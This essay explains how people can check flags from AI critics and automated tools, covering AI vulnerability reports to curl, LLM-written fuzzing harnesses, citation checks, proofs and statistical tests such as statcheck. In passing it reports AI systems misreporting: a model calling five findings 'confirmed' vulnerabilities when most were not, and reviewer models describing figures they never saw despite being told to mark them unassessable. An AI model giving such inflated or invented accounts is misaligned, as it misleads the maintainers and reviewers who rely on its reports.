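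In May, curl received a report from Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic at first withheld from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. The report listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". According to its notes on method, the model had rechecked every finding against the source code. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the security team spent several hours on the five findings. Three were about behaviour already described in curl's documentation, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a vulnerability of low severity. Rechecking the code had not established which behaviour the project considered acceptable.

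Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mostly marketing. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that others saw the result as a sign of curl's strong security. Either way, the short list is weak evidence about how many vulnerabilities Mythos would find in less thoroughly tested software. Mythos also reported about twenty problems that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and very few of these were false alarms.

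On November 5, 2026, curl received its first batch of findings from OSS-Scanner. In its email, Anthropic claimed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, each with its own report and reproducer. After several days of work, the team accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report described curl's correct behaviour as the flaw, so a checker who applied its proposed patch without working out what curl was supposed to do would have created the vulnerability the report warned about.

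| Reports to curl | Total | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, 2019 to 2023 | 415 | 64 (15%) | 77 (19%) | 274 (66%) |
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 (11%) | 36 (80%) | 4 (9%) |

A slightly smaller share of reports described vulnerabilities in the OSS-Scanner batch than in the early bounty years, but the share that described no real problem fell from 66% to 9%. The OSS-Scanner list therefore has a precision of 11% if a flag must describe a vulnerability and 91% if any real problem counts. The comparison with the early bounty years is rough because curl had raised its standard for vulnerabilities by November, so some of the 36 bugs might have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

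### Why a reproducer does not settle severity

The raised standard affects the counts so much because two people can watch the same run and judge its severity differently. In March 2022, a reporter showed that a malicious server could send curl into an endless loop by closing a connection in the middle of a message. Stenberg agreed that this happened and called it "a terribly annoying bug", but decided it was not a vulnerability. Any server can already stall a transfer forever if the application sets no time limit, so the bug seriously affected only applications that already allowed endless transfers. The reporter disagreed, but running the reproducer again would not have settled the dispute because they agreed about what curl did.

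A person checking a claimed vulnerability can reverse their own verdict. One Friday in April 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then withdrew the confirmation because the problem was "just a bug", as he recounts in *Daniel's week, April 18, 2026*.

The curl team has given up on CVSS, the best-known standard formula for scoring vulnerabilities. Its members instead pool their knowledge and choose one of four levels, often by comparing a new report with recent ones. Experience with the project is therefore important for a checker. Someone new to curl could run every reproducer in the OSS-Scanner batch and still not know which five the team would accept.

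The people making these judgements also have interests. Someone who reports a vulnerability gains money or reputation, while the maintainers have to write an advisory and register the flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. curl raised its standard when its team was overwhelmed with reports, and Stenberg acknowledges that this was partly to avoid useless work. A project faces some limits on how many reports it can dismiss this way. The CVE system has an appeals process, so someone else can register a real vulnerability that curl refuses to list. Since October 26, 2026, curl has also handled reports of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can challenge its assessment.

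### When the test causes the crash

curl's reports come from people and companies that usually want to be believed. Fuzzing produces claims about bugs in a more mechanical way. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and keeps those that crash it. To fuzz a library, which is code that other programs call, someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the inputs to the library. AI models now write many of these harnesses. Each crash comes with the input that caused it, so every claim has a reproducer, and yet most of the claims can be wrong.

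A crash may occur because the harness broke the library's rules. *MASFuzzer* (2026) presents a fuzzing system that found 43 distinct crashes, 27 of which came from the harness misusing the library. In 17 of those 27 cases, the harness did something the documentation ruled out, such as giving the wrong size for a block of memory. A similar system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes. Some of its harnesses called functions before the library was ready for them, and others freed memory that the library was still using. A checker who knows only that the program crashed would blame the library in all of these cases.

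Better checking can remove many of these errors. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system that automatically analyzes each crash, which cut the share of false positives to about 20%, compared with 94% to almost 100% for three other tools. These figures come from the system's own developers, who also reproduced the crashes themselves and eliminated 20 more false positives. In 12 of the 20, the system had missed a rule in the library's documentation. In *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, Sheng (2026) checks the harness before fuzzing begins, which caught 58 crashes that would otherwise have become false reports. A person can check a reproducer in the same way by comparing each of its calls with the documentation.

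Documentation does not always make clear whether a library or the program calling it should prevent a crash. *MASFuzzer* describes crashes that occur when a program passes a library a null pointer, which points to nothing. The developers of libtiff, an image library, think adding a check for this is valuable. The developers of libass, a subtitle library, think the calling program should avoid it. The same reproducer could therefore lead to a fix in one project and a rejection in the other. *FuzzAgent* suggests recording such decisions for each library so that the system can consult them. A human checker can get much of the same information by reading a project's closed reports.

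### Real bugs that people reject

Checkers also sometimes dismiss real bugs. *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey et al., 2010) describes the experience of selling Coverity, a tool that searches source code for bugs without running it. Users who did not understand a report tended to ignore it or label it a false positive, even when the bug was real. When the tool's reasoning was more complicated, users had to repeat more of it in their heads. The company dropped some kinds of analysis because their results were too hard to explain.

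An AI critic's explanation doesn't always help, even when it is in ordinary language. Stenberg says AI-written reports to curl now run to hundreds of lines and often repeat themselves, and he prefers a short opening paragraph written by a person. With a reproducer, a checker who is lost in the explanation can still see the failure, and may then keep the report open and ask someone who knows that part of the code.

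Nobody knows how many real vulnerabilities the curl team has rejected, because its counts depend on its own verdicts. In Kim and colleagues' study, a second scientist often accepted a flag that the first had rejected, and the same could happen with security reports. The curl team usually publishes the reports it rejects, and Stenberg says it will reassess an issue if someone makes a convincing argument.

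## Checking a source, a quotation or a claim that something is missing

When a critic says that a source doesn't support a claim, or that a paper leaves something out, someone usually has to check by reading the source or the paper, because there is no program to run. Much of this work takes patience rather than expertise, but the checker does need expertise to decide what a passage means to people in the field.

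### Five questions about a reference

A checker can work through a disputed reference by asking five questions. The quick ones come first, and a "no" can make the later ones unnecessary.

| Question | What to do | Who can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Search for the exact title and open the DOI, the permanent identifier of most journal articles | Anyone |
| Is it the one meant? | Compare authors, year, journal and version | Usually anyone |
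| Does it contain the passage? | Search the full text for the number or for distinctive words | Anyone who can get and read the text |
| Does the passage support the claim in context? | Read the surrounding text and the definitions of key terms | Anyone, if the two plainly conflict; otherwise someone who knows the field |
| Has it been corrected or superseded? | Look for notices on the publisher's page and for later work | Anyone for notices; often a specialist for later work |

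A made-up reference can combine real authors with a plausible title, or carry a DOI that belongs to a different article, so it helps to open the DOI and compare titles. The version of a paper also matters. Kim and colleagues gave their AI critics manuscripts from before peer review, so a criticism could be right about the manuscript but wrong about the published article.

Searching for a quotation is easy enough that some AI critics do it automatically. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic called Skepthical. One part of it has to back up each numerical error it reports with an exact quotation from the paper, and the system discards the finding if the quotation isn't there. A person can search for a quotation in a PDF reader, though the search may miss text in scanned pages and images.

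The fourth question is the hardest to answer without knowing the field, but some cases are clear. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) repeats two examples from a 1985 study of medical journals. In one, a claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome rested on sources that did not mention the condition. A layperson can confirm this by searching the sources for "Korsakoff" and for other names of the syndrome. In the other, an article referred to "42 patients" where its source had "42 abscesses in 40 patients". A layperson can see this mistake too, but it may not matter unless somebody uses the number to calculate a rate.

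Zubeldia and colleagues altered citations in real papers to see whether AI critics would notice, and some of the changes are harder to judge than others. In one paper, they changed the share of certain stars that have a giant planet in a wide orbit from 14.3% to 16.5%. A layperson can catch this by finding the number in the cited paper. In another, they removed the words "for several leptonic channels" from a sentence about what neutrino searches reveal about dark matter. A layperson can see that the cited paper limits its result to those channels, but would need a physicist to explain how much the limit matters.

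Readers who know the field usually still need to open the source. Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude sort the altered citations by what a reader would need to reject them. Claude judged that a reader who knew the field could reject 4 of the 45 in astrophysics papers and 14 of the 45 in machine learning papers without looking at the cited work.

A claim may be true even if its citation is wrong. The checker can therefore confirm a flag that the source does not support the sentence, but needs more evidence to confirm a flag that the sentence is false.

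### When the critic brings its own source

A critic may instead cite a source of its own against the work, and the checker must then ask the same five questions about that source. Suppose a chatbot's answer says that about one in six quotations in medical articles misrepresents its source. A critic objects that the figure is one in four and cites *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015). The article exists, and its abstract gives a total error rate of 25.4%. A checker can find this out in a minute or two, and one who stopped there would confirm the flag.

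But Baethge and Jergas, the same two researchers, published an update in 2025 that puts the rate at 16.9%. The rate fell because the method changed, not because authors had become more careful. Many of the older studies had divided the number of errors by the number of references, although authors often cite the same reference several times. In studies that counted both, each reference was quoted 1.56 times on average. If an article has 100 references, quotes them 156 times and makes 25 errors, the error rate is 25% per reference but only 16% per quotation. When Baethge and Jergas applied their new method to the 28 studies in their 2015 review, they got 17.0%. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, had already noticed the problem and estimated 14.5%.

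So the critic's source is real and contains the number, but the flag is still wrong. A layperson could find the newer article by searching for the authors' names. Understanding why it gives a lower rate takes longer because it means reading the methods, but it doesn't require medical training.

Context also matters for the flag about the molecular simulation program. The critic quoted two warnings from the SciPy documentation. One is that the function reports an error if a certain matrix is not "definite positive", which is the problem the critic described. The other is that if a matrix lacks the required symmetry, "no error will be reported but results will be wrong". A checker who reads quickly might combine the two and conclude that the program could silently produce wrong results, which is a more serious problem than the critic's source supports.

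The date of the cited evidence also needs checking. In nine comments, scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained that an AI critic had cited evidence that appeared after the manuscript. Authors cannot be blamed for overlooking work that did not exist yet, but the later evidence may be very useful to a reader who wants to know whether the paper's conclusion still holds.

### Deciding whether a source is reliable

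A source can pass all five checks and still be poor evidence, which is a particular concern when a critic relies on a website the checker doesn't know. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how people judge unfamiliar websites. They asked 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians with doctorates and 25 first-year Stanford students to think aloud while their screens were recorded. Participants could leave the website and search elsewhere online.

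In one task, participants had up to five minutes for each of two articles about bullying at school. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body with 64,000 members. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, which split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members. Participants received two points for describing the organisation specifically and correctly, one for a vague answer and none for a wrong one.

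| Average score out of 2 | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The College's website | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
| The Academy's website | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |

All the fact-checkers considered the Academy more reliable. Historians often thought both were reliable, and most students preferred the College.

The fact-checkers did better because they left the website almost immediately to find out who was behind it. One of them spent eight seconds on the College's page before searching for its name, and did not return to the article until 80 seconds into the task. Historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted its official-looking logo or domain name. The historians' scores are surprising because they evaluate documents for a living, although mostly on paper.

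Wineburg and McGrew tested only ten fact-checkers, so the exact scores are not very reliable. Their task was to recognise who was behind a website, which is different from deciding whether a passage supports a claim. Anyone can still copy the fact-checkers' method, but search engines now often show an AI-written answer above the results. A checker who works unaided has to skip that answer and open the pages.

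### Paywalls and other languages

If a source is behind a paywall, its public page is usually enough to confirm that it exists and is the right one, but rarely shows whether the full text contains a particular passage. A checker who has read only the abstract can't confirm that a passage is missing, because it may well be elsewhere in the article. Libraries can often get the article, and many authors post a free copy or send one on request. The free copy may be an earlier draft, so a number in it that differs from the one cited is weak evidence of an error.

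AI critics have similar problems with access. Skepthical downloads cited papers from arXiv, a free archive of research papers, so it cannot read articles available only from journals that charge for access. Other critics may not open the source at all. It helps to check whether a flag about a citation quotes the cited work, because a critic that doesn't quote it may be relying on its training data.

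The checker can use a translation program for a source in another language and still work unaided, provided they ask only for a translation and not for a verdict on the flag. Numbers, names and equations often need no translation. Relying on a translation is riskiest when the dispute depends on a single word, such as "may" or "not", so it then makes sense to ask someone who reads the language. If nobody can get or read the source, the flag remains undecided. Professional researchers have to accept this too. Baethge and Jergas included studies of Chinese, Dutch and German articles but could not obtain some Chinese papers.

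### Invented sources and invented figures

Language models sometimes invent references, and an invented one can look as complete as a real one. Good evidence about how often AI critics do this is hard to find, but a related study shows that they can describe material they were not given. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, had two AI models review 165 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. In some runs, the models received only the text and were told to write "not assessable" in the field for comments on figures. Half of these reviews described the figures anyway.

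The two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do this less often. Alharbi removed the reference lists from the papers, so the study can't show how often the models would have misused or invented references. The altered citations in Zubeldia and colleagues' study all pointed to real papers, so their results don't show this either.

An invented reference is probably the easiest bad citation to catch, because a search for the title finds nothing. A comment on a figure the model never saw is harder to check, because the figure exists and the model may have guessed some of its contents from the text. The checker has to compare every detail of the comment with the figure.

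If a critic's source turns out to be invented, the checker should disregard the source but may still have to check the problem the critic flagged.

### How often citations are wrong

The medical studies show that a critic's objection to a citation is plausible. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations, where a "quotation" is any claim attributed to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 8.0% of quotations contain a major error, which usually means that the source does not support the claim at all. Another 7.8% contain a minor error, such as a slightly wrong number. At the overall error rate of 16.9%, an article with 40 quotations would contain about seven faulty ones, including three with major errors.

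The total also includes some quotations that cite a review article for a result that first appeared elsewhere. Many researchers count these as errors because readers cannot find the original evidence in the cited source. A checker may need to follow such a reference to another paper and start again with the first question.

Individual studies found very different rates of wrong quotations, and Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find anything from 5% to 46%. They found no improvement since the 1980s. Prestigious journals did only slightly better than others, so a journal's reputation is a poor reason to dismiss a flag about a citation. In an earlier study they cite, 21% of wrong quotations were highly important to the article's message and only 5% were negligible, so such flags are rarely nitpicks.

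These are authors' mistakes, so they don't show how often checkers are wrong. The closest evidence is how well two checkers agree. Seven of the 46 studies reported this, with an average kappa of 0.73, compared with 0.28 in Kim and colleagues' study for whether flags were correct. If both checkers reject about 17% of quotations, a kappa of 0.73 means that when one finds an error, the other also finds it about 78% of the time. The corresponding figure for the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study was 36%.

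The comparison is rough because the studies used different definitions, and two people can agree on a wrong verdict. Still, the gap makes sense because someone checking a quotation has two texts to compare, while many of the scientists' flags required a judgement about what a good study should contain.

### How well AI critics check citations

Altered citations were the hardest errors to detect for most of the AI critics that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. Their benchmark uses copies of 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine learning papers, into which AI models inserted 357 errors, including 90 altered citations. The table gives the share of altered citations that five of the twelve systems found. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can also download papers. The long prompt contains detailed instructions for checking, and the short prompt only asks for a referee report.

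| System | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| Claude Code, long prompt | 26.7% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 20.9% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 18.2% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 22.2% | 28.9% |

Skepthical had a large lead in astrophysics because it always reads the cited papers it checks. Claude Code could have downloaded them too but never did. In machine learning, the other models could apparently recognise many of the errors from memory. Opening the source therefore helps most when the critic knows the literature least, and this is probably true of people too.

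Even Skepthical missed about half the altered citations, mainly because it never selected the sentences containing them for checking. It examines at most ten important claims per paper, plus up to three more that look suspicious. A checker therefore shouldn't assume that a citation is sound just because the critic didn't mention it.

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran the critics on the unaltered papers to see how often they raised false flags. In astrophysics, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were clearly false, except for two small open-weight models. In machine learning, the rates for the larger systems ranged from 3.5% to 22.7%. Seven of the 205 flags Skepthical raised were clearly false. Half of all the false flags were mathematical, but the study gives no separate rate for flags about citations.

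These rates are hard to compare with those in Kim and colleagues' study, which look worse because scientists rejected 14% to 18% of AI flags. Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clearly false flags and put ambiguous ones in a separate category. They also used AI models or automatic calculations to decide which flags were false, and no person checked those decisions.

### Looking for something that may not be there

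Checking a claim that something is missing also requires reading the paper. Kim and colleagues describe one such claim about a paper that projected future air pollution in China using CMIP6, a large international set of climate simulations. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that these simulations are known to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions, and that the paper did not adequately discuss or correct this bias. As evidence, it quoted the paper's statement that future concentrations were calculated from formulas and pollutant data.

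The scientist who rated the flag called it "factually incorrect". Lines 489 to 496 of the paper describe a calibration (Equation 5) that adjusts the simulated concentrations to match observations from 2012 to 2017. The critic was right that the simulations have this bias, so a checker who looked up only that claim might have confirmed the flag.

A layperson who has the line numbers can see that the paper contains a correction. Without them, a search for "bias" could fail if the paper uses "calibration" or "adjustment", so the checker should try several words and then read the methods section. A specialist would need to judge whether the calibration is good enough. For example, matching observations from 2012 to 2017 might not remove an error that changes as the air gets cleaner. But this would be a new objection, and the critic would have to provide evidence for it.

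Kim and colleagues think the critic makes false claims that something is missing because it has to read many files. When it runs out of room, it summarises what it has read and loses details. The scientists complained of such mistakes in 37 of their 260 comments on weaknesses, or 14%. That is a share of comments, so the share of "missing" claims that are wrong could be much higher or lower.

A checker could reject the air-quality flag after reading eight lines, but confirming it would have taken far longer. The median paper in the study has 8,500 words of main text, which takes 34 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Most papers also had more to search, as 83% had supplementary material and 74% came with code. The scientists spent less than ten minutes per criticism on average, but they judged about 36 criticisms of each paper, so they could reuse what they had read. A checker with several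 absence claims about the same work can save time in the same way, by listing the supposedly missing items and looking for them all in one reading.

Some claims that something is missing are correct, and checkers should not dismiss them just because they are tedious to confirm. In a paper about a radio telescope, Zubeldia and colleagues inserted a remark that certain measurements had looked worse "in our preliminary checks", but the paper reported no such checks. A critic who pointed this out would be right, but the checker would have to go through the results, the figures and the appendix to be sure.

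Anyone can see that a sentence has no citation, although the source may appear a few lines earlier. Deciding whether the sentence needs one takes knowledge of the field, because specialists don't cite a source for everything they consider common knowledge. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies, none of which measured how often authors leave out a necessary citation. They describe such omissions as harder to investigate than wrong citations.

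Checkers often won't have time to read everything. When they don't, they can report that they did not find the item and list the parts they read, so that someone else can read the rest.

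## Following a logical, mathematical or statistical objection

When a critic objects to a proof or a calculation, there may be no program to run and no source to look up, so the checker has to follow the reasoning. The checker restates the attacked step in their own words, tries it on a small case, checks what the objection assumes, and decides whether the error invalidates the result or can be repaired. The mathematics required ranges from none to a university course, depending on the objection.

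### A proof that all horses are one colour

A famous joke proof uses induction to argue that all horses have the same colour. Induction proves a statement for groups of one, then shows that if it holds for groups of any given size, it also holds for groups with one more member. A single horse matches itself. Now suppose that any n horses share a colour, and take n + 1 horses. Removing either the first horse or the last leaves n horses that share a colour. The horses in the middle belong to both groups, so all n + 1 horses match.

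Suppose a critic objects that the two groups in the proof that all horses are the same colour may not overlap. The disputed step assumes that at least one horse is in both groups. Anyone can check this in a minute by trying the smallest case, two horses. One group leaves out the first horse and the other leaves out the second, so each group contains one horse and no horse is in both. The step therefore doesn't show that the two horses are the same colour.

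A checker who tested the step on three horses and then on ten might wrongly dismiss the flag. The step works with three horses, because the middle horse is in both groups, and it works for every larger number too. It is safest to test the exact case that the objection describes.

The objection also assumes that the proof needs the step from one horse to two, which is correct because the proof directly establishes only the case of one horse. The rest of the proof would work if someone could show separately that any two horses are the same color. But a brown horse and a white horse are a counterexample, so the error can't be repaired.

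A checker can also test the reasoning by applying it to a statement known to be false. Suppose a student wants to prove that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too. The student writes n as 3k and finds that n² is 9k², which is a multiple of 3. A critic objects that this proves the reverse statement. A checker who isn't sure whether that matters can replace the 3 with a 4. The same argument would then prove that if n² is a multiple of 4, n is too, which is false, since 2² is a multiple of 4 and 2 is not. The objection is therefore right about the student's proof, although the original statement is true and can be proved in other ways.

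### Objections that need training

A small test case is harder to choose when the objection concerns infinitely many cases. For example, the powers of any number x between 0 and 1 eventually fall below 0.1, but the power needed depends on x. It is 4 for 0.5, 22 for 0.9 and 230 for 0.99. No single power is enough for every x, so mathematicians say that the bound is not uniform. A proof that uses one power for all x is wrong, but testing it on a single x won't reveal the error, because some power is enough for each x.

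In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built an AI checker from OpenAI's GPT-5 and ran it on published AI papers. One paper, from the 2020 ICLR conference, compared two methods of choosing an action from a continuous range. The first always picks a particular action, and the second picks at random. The proof divided the first method's probability by the second's and claimed that the ratio never exceeds the size of the range. The checker objected that this bound was invalid.

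To see why, suppose we cut the range into 10 equal pieces. The fixed choice is certain to land in one of them, while the random choice lands in that same piece with probability 1/10, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 10. With 1,000 pieces, the ratio is 1,000. The proof uses the ratio at a single point and bounds it by 1, but the ratio grows without limit as the pieces shrink to a point.

A layperson can follow this arithmetic, but without some training in probability theory would probably not think to divide the range or know that the proof depends on single points. The human reviewer who confirmed the flag also traced which results relied on the faulty bound, and found that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

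### Whether the error can be repaired

Many correct objections do little damage. In another paper that Bianchi and colleagues discuss, the proof had to show that a certain way of measuring size follows the usual rules. One rule is that the size of a sum is at most the sum of the sizes, but the proof treated the two as equal. This is wrong even for ordinary numbers, since the sizes of 3 and −3 add up to 6 but their sum has size 0. Replacing the equals sign with "at most" repairs the step, because the rule requires only that. The AI checker suggested this correction.

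An objection to one step can also understate the problem. A paper on neural networks for graphs, which are sets of points and connections, claimed that under certain conditions its method never gives two different graphs the same description. The AI checker objected to one inference in the proof. That left open whether a better proof existed, so the human reviewer looked for a counterexample to the theorem and found two graphs with two unconnected points each. The network gives each point a new value and then collects all the old and new values:

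| | Old values | New values | Final description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Second graph | 1 and 3 | 0 and 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The graphs differ but their descriptions are the same, so the theorem is false and a new proof would not fix it. Anyone can see this in the table, but someone with training still has to confirm that the theorem's conditions allow a network that turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 2.

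The AI checker and the human reviewer sometimes disagreed about how much an error mattered. One paper said that the product of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite. This is false in general, though it sounds plausible because the property is roughly the matrix version of not being negative. For example, the matrices with rows (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), (1, 1) are both positive semidefinite, but their product gives −1 when tested with the vector (2, −1). The AI checker called the mistake minor and the human reviewer called it substantive. To settle this, a checker has to see how the paper uses the claim. As the AI checker noted, the determinant of the product is still the product of the two determinants, so an argument that needs only the determinant would still hold.

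### An impossible average

The objection may rest on a false premise. In one of Bianchi and colleagues' cases, a paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the software that converted the PDF to text dropped the square root. The AI checker objected to 1/n, which the paper had never claimed. In another case, a paper defined Z as a list of probabilities, but the AI checker treated Z as something else, probably because other papers use the letter differently. A person checking an objection should therefore restate the disputed step from the original work, not from the critic's version.

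Numerical objections have premises too. The GRIM test checks whether an average is possible given the number of answers. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people rated their mood from 1 to 7, with an average of 5.19, and a critic says this is impossible. If everyone gave one whole number, the total is also a whole number. 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21, so no total gives 5.19 and the critic's arithmetic is right.

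The test is quite sensitive with so few people. The average of 28 whole numbers can end in only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals, so a random typing error in the decimals would give an impossible average about 72% of the time. But the flag depends on there having been exactly 28 answers. If one person skipped the question, the average is possible, because 140/27 rounds to 5.19.

Mood questionnaires also often ask several questions and average the answers. *grim-stats*, the documentation of a software tool for the GRIM test, includes a setting for the number of questions, with a default of 1. A critic or a person who leaves it at 1 may flag correct results. Here is what happens to 5.19 as the number of questions changes:

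| Questions per person | Total answers | Nearest possible averages | Is 5.19 possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 5.18 and 5.21 | No |
| 2 | 56 | 5.18 and 5.20 | No |
| 3 | 84 | 5.19 | Yes |
| 4 | 112 | 5.19 | Yes |

With four questions, every two-decimal average is possible, so the test can no longer detect an impossible one. The division takes a minute, but the checker also has to find out from the methods section how the researchers calculated the score. The checker needs some statistical knowledge to realise that this matters, and that the test doesn't apply in this form if the score is a weighted average or has been adjusted for age.

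If the flag still holds after these checks, the checker knows that the reported numbers can't all be right. The average or the number of people could be wrong. A slip from 5.18 to 5.19 rarely affects a conclusion, but several impossible averages in one paper would be a good reason to ask for the data.

### What happened when statcheck flagged psychology papers

Psychologists argued about software that flags statistical errors long before language models wrote critiques. The program statcheck, from Tilburg University, looks for results such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The t-value measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, and 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect, and psychologists usually call a result significant if p is below .05. Because t and the degrees of freedom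 determine p, statcheck can recalculate p and flag a mismatch with the reported value.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, use this example to explain how the program statcheck handles rounding. A t of 2.0 gives p = .055, which seems to contradict a reported p < .05. But the t may have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05, and the upper end gives p = .0498, so statcheck accepts the result. In a sample of more than 250,000 results, statcheck found at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic in half of the papers that reported such tests. In one paper in eight, a mismatch changed whether a result was significant.

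In 2016, Chris Hartgerink, a PhD student at Tilburg, ran the program statcheck on more than 50,000 papers. He posted a report on each to PubPeer, a website where people discuss published research, and the papers' authors received emails. Retraction Watch's *Here’s why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer* describes the annoyance this caused. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop received an email about a paper in which the program had found no errors. Hartgerink told Retraction Watch that people always needed to check the program's results by hand.

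One psychologist did so for two of his own papers. Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, found that most of the flags were wrong:

| | Tests in the paper | Tests statcheck read | Flags | Real mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 paper | 98 | 86 | 18 | 4 |
| 2012 paper | 82 | 51 | 17 | 1 |

Only 5 of the 35 flags were right, a precision of 14%. The main cause of the false flags was a correction that researchers apply when they measure the same people repeatedly and the data violate an assumption of the statistical test. The correction shrinks the degrees of freedom, which raises the p-value. Researchers usually report the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom, so the numbers don't match, though others in the field know how to read them. A paper that should have used the correction but didn't would pass the check.

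Someone who understands the correction can sort many of these flags quickly. The correction makes p larger, so it explains why Schmidt reported F(3, 21) = 3.37 with p = .053 when statcheck calculated .038. It can't explain why he reported F(1, 7) = 3.74 with p = .035 when statcheck calculated .094, because the reported p is too small. In the 2015 paper, all four flags of this second type were real mistakes, and the other 14 were false alarms.

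In *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), the German Psychological Society asked that authors be able to check and comment before anyone publicly flagged their papers. It worried that a false flag could damage a researcher's reputation and would be hard to remove. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), Nuijten, Hartgerink and the other developers replied that no diagnostic tool is perfectly accurate, and that writing to authors privately about errors had led to no documented corrections. In a separate letter with the same title, Hartgerink (2016) admitted that Statcheck had misread one type of result in 151 of 50,845 papers and promised new reports. He also mentioned a group of authors who had found real mistakes through their report, one of whom called it a "great service".

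*The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017) reports an overall accuracy of 96.2% to 99.9%, depending on the settings. This later study need not contradict Schmidt, because accuracy counts every correct result that the program does not flag, and most results are correct. Suppose 50 results in 1,000 are wrong, which is close to the 4.3% that an earlier check by hand had found. At the study's lowest figures, statcheck would flag 85.3% of the wrong results and pass 96% of the correct ones. It would be right about more than 95% of all results while raising 43 real flags and 38 false ones, so almost half of its flags would be false.

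Bishop had said she would be fine with a check that was 99% accurate, but by the same calculation, about one in six of its flags would still be false. The share of false flags was much higher for Schmidt's papers because they used the correction throughout. The 2017 study found that such corrections were more common than the developers had first estimated but did not explain the high overall rate of mismatches in psychology.

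These accuracy figures also cover only results that statcheck can read. In the earlier comparison with a check by hand, it read 67.5% of all results. Böschen (2024) showed in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* that a semicolon instead of a comma makes it skip a result. He also gave it 52 made-up results, each labelled with a different upper-case or lower-case letter. None was a chi-square test, a common type of statistical test, but statcheck treated 43 of them as chi-square tests. Böschen concludes that nobody should use statcheck to look for errors. That seems too strong for authors who check their own papers before publication, since they know which corrections they made and can dismiss a false flag in seconds. The publisher PsychOpen has used statcheck in roughly this way since 2017, asking authors to correct mismatches after acceptance but before publication.

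Even a correct flag from statcheck doesn't show which reported number is wrong. The manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, notes that the mistake may be in the test statistic or the degrees of freedom rather than the p-value. One of Schmidt's five real mistakes was a wrong F value and two were wrong degrees of freedom. A checker often can't tell which number to correct without the data or the original software output.

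### How well people judge proofs

Proofs can't be checked by recalculating a formula, and students are poor at judging them. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four arguments for the statement that if n² is a multiple of 3, so is n. One argument was valid and three had serious logical errors. The students tended to focus on surface features, and at first they did no better than chance. Their judgements improved during the interviews, as questions made them reconsider the arguments. This is encouraging for checkers, since a good flag also directs attention to a particular step.

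*How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes another study, in which 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Counting only the verdicts would have made it seem that three times as many students understood the flaw.

Weber gave the same four arguments about multiples of 3 to eight research mathematicians, none of whom specialised in number theory. Six judged all four in less than ten minutes, and the other two took up to twenty. He then gave them up to 45 minutes for four harder arguments from the level of an advanced undergraduate course, three of which were valid. Five of the eight had time for only two of these. The mathematicians sometimes rigorously proved a doubtful step, but they also tried examples, much as a checker would try a small case.

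These participants had to decide whether a proof was valid without anyone naming a flaw, so the times don't show how long it takes to check a reported flaw. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) comes closer to that task. In this study, 109 research mathematicians judged an argument in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. When those who had accepted the argument then saw a reason that others had given for rejecting it, most did not change their minds.

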